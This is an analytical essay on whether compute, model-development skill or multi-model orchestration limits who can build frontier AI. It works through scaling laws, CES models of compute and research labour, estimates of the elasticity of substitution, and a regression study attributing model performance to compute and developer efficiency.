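# What limits who can build frontier AI: compute, the ability to develop models, or systems that combine models

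## Three candidate inputs and what makes one of them binding

Frontier AI is AI at the highest level of general capability shown by any released or publicly documented system at a given date. In November 2026, the frontier systems were Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts them at the top of the research institute's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Few companies get this far, and people who study the industry disagree about what holds the others back. Some point to advanced chips, which are expensive and hard to get. Others point to the skill needed to develop a strong model with those chips. A more recent view is that a company can skip the largest training runs and combine existing models into a system that performs like a stronger one.

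### What the three inputs look like

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more computing capacity than any other known AI site. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or the work of that many H100 chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, released the H100 in 2022 at $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a kind of chip first used for computer graphics that suits AI because it does many simple calculations at once. Compute is the processing that AI chips do or could do, and engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

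MiniMax, a Chinese developer that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, rents all its research compute from cloud providers. According to its listing documents, it spent $141 million on this compute in the year to September 2025 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Many firms could spend that much and still not produce a model. MiniMax supplies the people, methods, data, engineering and management that turn the rented compute into language and video models. We call this ability model-development capacity.

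Combining models has also led to a product, Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. To a customer, it looks like one model at one address. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, a language model that the company trained as an orchestrator reads each request. It either answers the request itself or passes it to other models, some of them owned by other companies, and merges their responses. Software like this is called a multi-model system.

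### How a frontier model is made

A model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. First, staff collect and clean the data, which can take a lot of labour. During pre-training, a language model predicts what comes next in an immense amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

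Developers make the base model useful through post-training. They give it worked examples to imitate and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. The score may come from people's preferences or from a check that a sum is right or a program runs. Bengio and colleagues rate post-training as needing a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of labour, although artificially generated data is starting to reduce the labour. Some developers use a shortcut called distillation, in which they train their model on the outputs of a stronger one.

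Before deployment, developers wrap the model in a harness, software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. Customers then use it over the internet or, if its weights are open, download it and run it themselves. ChatGPT already combines several models of different sizes behind one chat window. So frontier companies also combine models, and they can gain whatever that adds.

AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas before and between those runs. Inference compute runs the finished model, for users or for the developer's own work. The big training run is a small part of the cost, though it gets most of the public attention. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final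 runs of models it released. The split is probably less lopsided in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Training and inference also overlap somewhat, since much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts that can then be scored.

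### Where the argument comes from

The case for compute dates from January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, while design details such as the network's depth made little difference within a wide range. In October 2022 the United States began broadly restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that makes most sense if chips are what a rival lacks. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the o1 figure a guess. The tenfold gap in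 compute had produced a much smaller gap in results, which reopened the argument about how much skill in developing models matters.

Kaplan's curves are what people mean by a scaling law. The basic form is

L = L₀ + a / C^α

where L is the loss (the prediction error), C is compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and α are numbers that researchers fit to the results of actual training runs. The exponent α tends to be small for language models. Take 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss would take about a million times the compute.

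This arithmetic can support both sides. Gains at the frontier require enormous multiples of compute, which favours whoever has the most chips, but a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with only about 12% more loss above the floor. The 12% figure doesn't show how much the gap matters in practice, because loss is not the same thing as the ability to write software or prove theorems. The curve also describes only what happens when a developer adds compute to a given recipe. A better recipe gives a different curve, and the advocates of talent have in mind the ability to find better recipes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions that slopes differ between experimental regimes and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model.

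### What "binding" means

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise the result most while more of the others would add little. An extended version of the scaling law makes the idea exact:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Suppose the term for the number of parameters, N, contributes 0.50 to a model's loss, and the term for the amount of data, D, contributes 0.05. Unlimited data would reduce the loss by at most 0.05, while a network big enough to halve the parameter term would reduce it by 0.25. Size is the binding constraint in this case, but once the network has grown enough, data becomes the binding constraint, even if the amount of data hasn't changed.

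The same thing happens in chip factories. Advanced AI chips require both lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and a special fast memory that comes mostly from three firms. But Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the tightest limit on output in late 2025, so another memory plant would have raised output more than another lithography machine.

Every frontier model took a great deal of compute, which shows that compute is necessary but not, as people often argue, that it is the binding constraint. It seems doubtful that anyone with enough chips could build a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and SpaceXAI has since begun renting some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. The rentals are weak evidence, because SpaceXAI may simply want the income, but they mean that owning the chips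 and making the best model are separate achievements.

People also confuse scarcity with importance. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, is about as important as anything in the field, but any developer can use it for free, so it can't explain why one developer is ahead of another. Chips are both important and scarce, though some evidence of their scarcity is stronger than the rest. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times what it did five years earlier, after inflation. This is weaker evidence, because newer chips also do far more work. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Stronger evidence is that memory is in short supply and that the leaders of most major AI companies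 say publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Even this doesn't show what the extra chips would be for. A company that is short of chips to serve its customers may have all it needs to train its next model.

### First, later, or for everyone

Which input is binding depends on what a developer is trying to do. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can't directly push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. A company that wants to reach a new capability before anyone else therefore has to find out for itself which ideas work. That takes both compute to run experiments and the judgement to pick experiments worth running, and neither is much use without the other.

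Matching a frontier capability some months later is much easier than reaching it first. A developer's lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and that developer reaching it. Followers know the capability is possible, can read whatever has come out about it, and can train on the leader's outputs. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering), several developers had their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Fitting on one card makes a model cheaper to run, but it is very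 little evidence of what the model cost to make.

If following takes fewer resources than leading, followers should use a smaller share of their compute on experiments and a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, whose split resembled OpenAI's. A sample of three companies is too small to support much of a conclusion.

When a company serves a model to many people, someone has already paid for the research, but every request uses chips, and OpenAI has around a billion users. Reasoning models need more processing per answer, as do systems that consult several models for one question. Compute is therefore very likely to be the binding limit for a company at this stage, whatever limited it during development. The kind of chip also matters more, because memory and the links between chips affect how fast a model runs. Epoch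 AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Who holds which position

IAPS and Epoch AI argue that compute is the binding input. Developers use it at nearly every step, from early experiments to serving customers, and none has ever had enough. Better methods don't remove a tenfold lead in chips, because the company with more chips can adopt them too. To narrow the gap, an advance has to help the company with fewer chips more than its richer rival. Epoch AI argues that inventing new methods doesn't do this, since testing them takes compute and the richest companies probably also have the best researchers. Copying doesn't either, because the leaders can copy too. Distillation does, but Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. IAPS adds that because a handful of firms control the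 supply of chips, governments can restrict it, much as the Allies could restrict oil in the Second World War.

This argument is strong, but it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough by a company with few chips. The point about oil is a separate claim, because an input can be easy to control without being the most important one, and governments have an obvious temptation to confuse the two.

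The best-known case for talent comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that most researchers find skilled colleagues or usable datasets harder to get than compute. Most AI research is very different from training a frontier language model, so a government that provides or withholds chips will greatly affect some parts of the field and barely affect others. Providing more compute may even widen inequalities if it goes to people who already know how to use it. Musser wrote in an opinion piece that policy should fit the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

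Those anomalous models are the ones at issue here. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and wanted more. CSET can therefore be right about the field while Epoch AI is right about the frontier. An argument that talent limits the frontier would instead have to claim that, of two organisations with equal chips, one will reliably build the better model, by a margin the other couldn't make up by buying more chips.

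Sakana AI argues for combining models, because models from different companies are good at different things, even within a single field such as competitive programming. On this view, a system that chooses the right models to call and uses one to check another's work can beat every model it contains. It also improves whenever somebody releases a better model, without a big training run of its own, and it can switch suppliers if one cuts off access. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) concludes that progress "need not depend solely on access to the largest training runs". The company says the stronger version of its product performs on a par with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which the product can call. If that holds up, the system is better than any of the models in it. For now, the claim comes from the company selling the product, and it rests on comparing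 Sakana AI's own measurements with scores the other developers reported for their own models.

The word "solely" matters in that conclusion because the technical report presents orchestration as a complement to larger models, and some of the models Fugu calls are frontier models that other companies trained on very large amounts of compute. In a later announcement, Sakana AI makes the stronger claim that the most capable AI will come from many models working together. The two claims need different evidence. Fugu only has to beat the models inside it to show that combination is a useful complement. To show that combination can replace a frontier developer, Fugu would have to stay at the frontier after the companies there stopped selling it access, using only open-weight models and Sakana AI's own.

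## Economic models of how compute and research labour combine

The debate over whether chips or talent matters more is partly about how well one can substitute for the other. If a good team learns as much from ten experiments as a mediocre team learns from a hundred, a developer can make up for missing chips by hiring well. But hiring won't help much if every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute. Economists have a standard formula for measuring how well one input can replace another, and several have applied it to AI research. They mostly wanted to study whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which also determines how much a developer short of chips can gain by hiring.

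### The formula and an example

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is research output, here the pace at which a developer finds better methods. K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and r is calculated from s to keep the formula short. The scarcer input sets a ceiling on output only when s is below 1. When s is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

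If a = 0.5 and today's compute and research labour are K = 1 and L = 1, output is also 1. Suppose a company then hires until L = 10 without adding compute. With s = 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Further hiring shrinks the second term in the denominator towards zero, so output can never pass 1/0.5, or 2. With s = 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3, and further hiring raises it without limit.

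| s | Output at L = 10 | Output at L = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

The column for L = 10 shows why s is hard to estimate. A company that grew its staff tenfold would see fairly similar results whether s was 0.71 or 1, even though 0.71 implies a low ceiling and 1 implies none.

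When s is low, the scarcer input limits output, and that can be either compute or labour. With s = 0.5 and L at 10, doubling the staff adds about 5% to output, while doubling compute adds about 83%. Because the formula is symmetrical when a = 0.5, a company with ten times the chips and today's staff would also produce 1.8, but it would be short of people.

### What laboratories bought when prices changed

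A developer that wants a given amount of research for the least money will choose its inputs so that

ln(K/L) = constant + s × ln(w/p)

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes a hundred times cheaper relative to wages. With s = 0.5, the developer buys ten times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill shrinks to a tenth of what it was relative to its payroll. With s = 2, it buys ten thousand times as much, and the compute bill grows a hundredfold relative to payroll. So it is possible to estimate s from what companies bought as prices moved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024.

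They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, compute prices from chip rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI. DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early accounts gave reliable wage data, and job adverts and salary websites filled the gaps. They had almost no data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

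In the baseline model, K is the quantity of experiment compute. The estimate of s is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data. If the model is right, the true value is probably within two standard errors of the estimate. An s of 2.58 would make compute and labour good substitutes, so a fixed amount of one would not put a ceiling on output.

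Their frontier-experiments model replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs:

E = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the real run is just as informative, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of s falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included. In theory s can't be negative, but zero is well within the margin of error. If s is zero, more researchers add nothing unless the number of frontier experiments grows too.

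The answer reverses because one model uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment at frontier size. A unit of compute became far cheaper over the decade and wages didn't fall, yet the companies bought so much compute that its share of the research budget rose. Buyers do that when the cheap input is a good substitute for the expensive one. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If compute gets ten times cheaper and the frontier run gets a hundred times bigger, an experiment at frontier size costs ten times more. In the second model, the companies spent a rising share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

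Neither estimate is solid. Using only the years since 2020 lowers the baseline figure to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and another way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but that overstates the agreement, because 0.89 is below 1 and the baseline is above it. The frontier-experiments estimate has a worse problem because the data fix experiment compute at a third of training compute. The ratio inside E therefore never changes, and only headcount can change the balance between experiments and staff. The ratio is also doubtful, because Denain and Wu's later figures show OpenAI spending about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. An error here would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

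Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline model were correct. This is a reason to lean towards the frontier-experiments model, but only a weak one, since both models could be wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

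### Is there a hard ceiling?

Before anyone had estimated s for AI companies, the case for a ceiling relied on estimates from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put s for workers and machines at about 0.7. In the CES formula with equal weights, that value would limit the speed-up of AI research on fixed compute to about sixfold, however many excellent researchers joined. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply from the research group Forethought, gives economic estimates that would put the maximum speed-up anywhere from about twofold to a hundredfold, and argues that even these figures are probably too low for AI.

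Forethought argues, in part, that factory studies are a poor guide to automated research. The studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also count additional workers without allowing for cleverer or faster ones. Substitution also gets easier with time, because a company can reorganise around whatever it has plenty of. This may take a factory years, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

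Forethought also argues that labour can make each experiment more productive. Researchers can design better tests, stop failing ones early and try ideas on small models first, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If compute efficiency doubles, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given capability, so the supply of experiments can grow without more chips.

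The frontier-experiments model was built to address this last point. A company that uses its efficiency gains to train a more capable model has to test ideas for that model, so the gains cancel out. Forethought replies that progress in methods didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is a good reply about the world as a whole, but it is weaker for a single company, which could have kept running hundreds of tests at a thousandth of frontier size by increasing its test budget in step with its training budget. A company could also stop increasing the size of its models for a while and use every efficiency gain to run more experiments.

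The formula gives absurd results when its starting point has far too little compute or labour. Economists at an imaginary laboratory with today's researchers and one abacus instead of chips could set K = 1 and L = 1 for their present position. Using s = 0.7, they would conclude that no quantity of modern chips could make their research more than about six times faster. Economists at a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher would likewise conclude that billions of geniuses could speed up its research only sixfold. A ceiling of "six times today's pace" therefore assumes that compute and labour happen to be in balance today.

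Defenders of the formula can answer that the abacus laboratory would know it was out of balance, because another researcher would be worth nothing to it. Equal weights at the starting point would therefore be wrong for that laboratory. AI companies today pay a great deal for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither input has become worthless and makes equal weights a reasonable starting guess.

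That preserves the starting point but is hard to reconcile with history. Compute for AI experiments has grown by many more orders of magnitude since 2012 than the research workforce has. If s were well below 1, compute should by now be so plentiful relative to researchers that more of it hardly helps, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on it, which they aren't. The difficulty mostly goes away if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, because their number hasn't grown nearly as much.

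A thought experiment poses a harder problem even for that version. Suppose a company had OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be odd for the benefit of better and faster researchers to run out at exactly OpenAI's current level. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can accept the coincidence and point out that OpenAI's researchers keep asking for more compute, while the slow company's staff would have more than they could use. That position is consistent, but I find it hard to see why it would be true. The thought experiment doesn't, however, rule out a ceiling at ten or thirty times today's pace.

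Forethought's best guess was that s lies between about 0.83 and 1. It gave a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute (training compute multiplied by compute efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. It also said the exact value of s within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the value appears to matter sooner in the table, where at L = 1,000 the speed-up is tenfold for s = 0.83 and 32-fold for s = 1.

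### When AI does the research

The CES formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs that a company buys, but AI systems that do research use compute to supply labour. Whitfill and Wu define research labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that a company's inference compute can run. Once AI can do a researcher's whole job, a shortage of chips also means a shortage of research labour.

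Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run AI systems equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces on a research task that takes a person up to a day. The result is 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

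How the value of human researchers changes depends on whether any tasks remain that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks and sets s at 0.61, a figure from Epoch AI's model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. The people doing the remaining tasks become more valuable as everything else becomes abundant, because their work limits total output.

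The supply of AI labour is limited, though, because each task that AI learns to do spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly. Only better efficiency gets more work out of those chips. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerates without more chips or people, and in 80% of all the simulations, efficiency is a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do. The inputs are uncertain, and Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute, which would presumably make acceleration harder.

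Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must speed up research for AI progress to sustain itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, and past results imply that doubling compute efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They estimate that compute efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would therefore have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

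The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. They conclude that AI isn't yet producing a self-sustaining acceleration but that its contribution is growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so at least one company is already turning much more of its compute into labour.

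Some evidence suggests that the returns to this kind of labour diminish early. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on human labour declined less. The agents' results come from a single run.

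### Methods that need large training runs

Even an excellent research team may discover methods that a developer with few chips can't use. Cunningham and colleagues compare two ways in which algorithms and training compute might combine:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, both formulas give 100. If the algorithms then become ten times better while compute stays at 10, multiplication gives 1,000, but the min formula still gives 100 because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of the better algorithms. If compute then rises to 100 as well, both give 10,000.

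The choice of formula matters for the argument that good methods spread and help everyone. Suppose a leader with T = 100 and a rival with T = 10 both use algorithms of quality 100. Under simple multiplication, the leader is ahead by 10,000 to 1,000. Under the min formula, it is ahead by 10,000 to 100. C is an abstract index, so the size of the gap means little, but under the min formula, copying more of the leader's methods won't help the rival until it has more chips.

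Cunningham and colleagues offer the min formula as an extreme case. Experiments lend some support to the idea behind it, having found that much of the measured progress in methods helps mainly in large runs. The idea also affects forecasts of what automated research could do. Chan and colleagues point out that past estimates of the returns to research come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have needed the extra chips. However, DeepSeek's success with R1 would be surprising if the extreme version were true.

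Another, more hopeful explanation for why methods favour large runs is that AI companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would suit it. A company with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of adaptation directed technical change. It would let automated research keep making progress on fixed compute, and it would give a developer with few chips a better option than copying the leader.

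### A developer with a tenth of the chips

Suppose the leading company has K = 1 and L = 1, and a rival has equally good researchers but K = 0.1. With a = 0.5 again, the CES formula gives the number of researchers the rival would need to match the leader's pace of research.

| s | Researchers needed, compared with the leader |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 0.83 | 81 times as many |
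| 0.71 | impossible; at most 57% of the leader's pace |
| 0.5 | impossible; at most 20% of the leader's pace |

So talent can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips only if s is close to 1 or higher. Under Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, the rival could catch up with about two and a half times the staff. Under their frontier-experiments estimate, it could not catch up with any number of staff if it wanted to train a model as large as the leader's. If it settled for a model a tenth of the size, it could run as many full-size tests as the leader. Compute therefore limits a leader much more than a follower.

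The table covers the pace of original research, but companies that are behind can copy others' work. It also rests on the assumption that a better researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones, which leaves little room for the effects of data, management or the judgement to drop a bad project. Whitfill and Wu's method removes any lasting difference in productivity between companies before estimating s. This is a sensible way to isolate substitution, but those differences matter most to people who think the ability to develop models limits who can build frontier AI. Even a perfect estimate of s wouldn't show whether one company consistently does better than another with the same chips and number of people.

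Holding K fixed also fits some companies better than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that economic output in their wider model can represent a single firm's revenue, so better models bring in money that pays for more chips and data. The table describes a company that can't get chips at any price. A company that can buy them at the market price is limited by its budget instead, and it can use s to decide how to divide the money.

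Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the compute needed for experiments grows with the size of frontier runs. They want governments to consider requiring developers to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they produce, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

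## Statistical comparisons across many models

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company divides its money between chips and people, but they can see how its models score on public tests and can often estimate how much compute went into training. With enough models, a researcher can work out how much scores rise with compute and how much they depend on the developer. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They also find large differences in skill between developers, which matter mainly below the frontier.

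### The regression, term by term

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, with an adjustment for lucky guesses. The equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. It equals 0 for a score of 50%, about −1.4 for 20% and about 1.4 for 80%. Log-odds suit test scores because scores can't exceed 100%, and each extra point gets harder to gain near that limit.

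C is training compute, which Mertens and colleagues calculate as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. The coefficient β is the rise in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute. The constant β₀ only sets the overall level.

The term δ depends only on which of the study's three periods a model came out in, so it measures progress that the whole field shares. The periods end in September 2023, June 2024 and March 2025.

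The term ν, the "secret sauce" of the title, depends on the developer. Ten well-known developers each have their own value, and the rest fall into three groups according to how much compute their models use. The term includes anything that makes a company's models consistently better than others of the same compute and date, such as good engineering, good data or distillation from a stronger model.

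The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model. It may come from specialised training, a lucky run or a change in the company's methods.

Each of these advantages, δ, has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). The estimate of β is 0.79, and δ for the last period is 0.69 higher than for the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. By the same conversion, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft and Nvidia are about 61 times as efficient. Efficiency also varies widely within a company. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period.

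Over the same years, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. One way to compare these multiples is to apply each advantage in turn to a model that scores 20%.

| Advantage | Equivalent multiple of compute | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared progress over the whole period | 7.5 | 33% |
| 90th rather than 10th percentile model | 41 | 47% |
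| Most efficient developer rather than a small one | 61 | 51% |
| Growth in compute at the frontier | 5,000 | 82% |

The calculation for shared progress starts from log-odds of −1.39, a score of 20%, and each tenfold gain adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A 7.5-fold gain is 0.875 of a tenfold step on the logarithmic scale, so it adds 0.875 × 0.79, or 0.69. This raises the log-odds to −0.70, a score of 33%. A 5,000-fold gain is 3.7 tenfold steps, so it adds 3.7 × 0.79, or 2.9.

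Below the frontier, efficiency matters much more. During the study, the least compute a major developer used to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell about 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Part of this drop comes from how compute is counted. The model at the end of the 50-fold drop is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and distilling from it, and its compute figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

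### How much of the frontier result survives checking

Across all 809 models in the study, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains roughly a sixth, and nearly half is particular to the individual model. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. The study's much higher figure for compute, 80–90%, comes from dividing up the score of a single top model.

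Dividing up one model's score requires choosing a nonzero amount of compute to count from, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The published shares, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, are both consistent with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting from 10²² FLOP would give roughly 52% and 81%. The starting point is arbitrary, so the exact percentages mean little.

The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. The log-odds rose by 2.5: compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the move from Meta to OpenAI 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute. On these figures, compute alone more than accounts for the improvement.

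However, GPT-4.5's training compute of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP is an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls to 2.1, which is still most of the rise. The result also depends on the coefficient β, which is only 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers, compared with 1.10 among their 61 smaller ones. At 0.47, shared progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 50 instead of 7.5. Growth in compute then contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5, which is still the largest share, but its lead is much smaller than in the headline result.

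Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. In that version, the top model is DeepSeek V3, and frontier compute grows about 80-fold. They report that scaling remains the main source of progress, contributing 1.5 to the log-odds. The table behind this claim has a mistake, because its rows add up to 1.2, its stated total is 2.5, and the two scores imply a rise of about 1.8.

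A more serious problem is the study's compute figure for DeepSeek V3, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. This is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. The gap is probably because the study's formula counts all of a model's parameters, while V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of them for each token. With Epoch AI's figure, frontier compute grew only about fivefold between Llama 2 70B and V3. If β stayed the same, that would explain less than a third of the rise, and the check meant to confirm the role of compute would instead be evidence against it. The lower figure would also mean that the study understates DeepSeek's efficiency. Correcting the figures for every mixture-of-experts model could change β as well, so the full effect is hard to predict.

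The study also provides little evidence about the companies that were at the frontier. Its central estimate makes OpenAI about ten times as compute-efficient as a small developer, but the error range runs from well below one to several hundred times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. Most of the data come from open-weight models, many of which are slight variations on each other. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores, 770 of the entries are based on just 211 base models.

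GPT-4.5 is also a questionable choice of frontier model. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Yet o1 came out before GPT-4.5 and scored higher, 2.28 to 2.09, on a scale that combines 38 tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI guesses that o1's training compute was about a hundredth of the figure Mertens and colleagues use for GPT-4.5. These numbers are rough and come from different sources, and o1 uses more compute for each answer. Still, the best model of early 2025 probably wasn't the one with the most training compute. When Mertens and colleagues put the reasoning models back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

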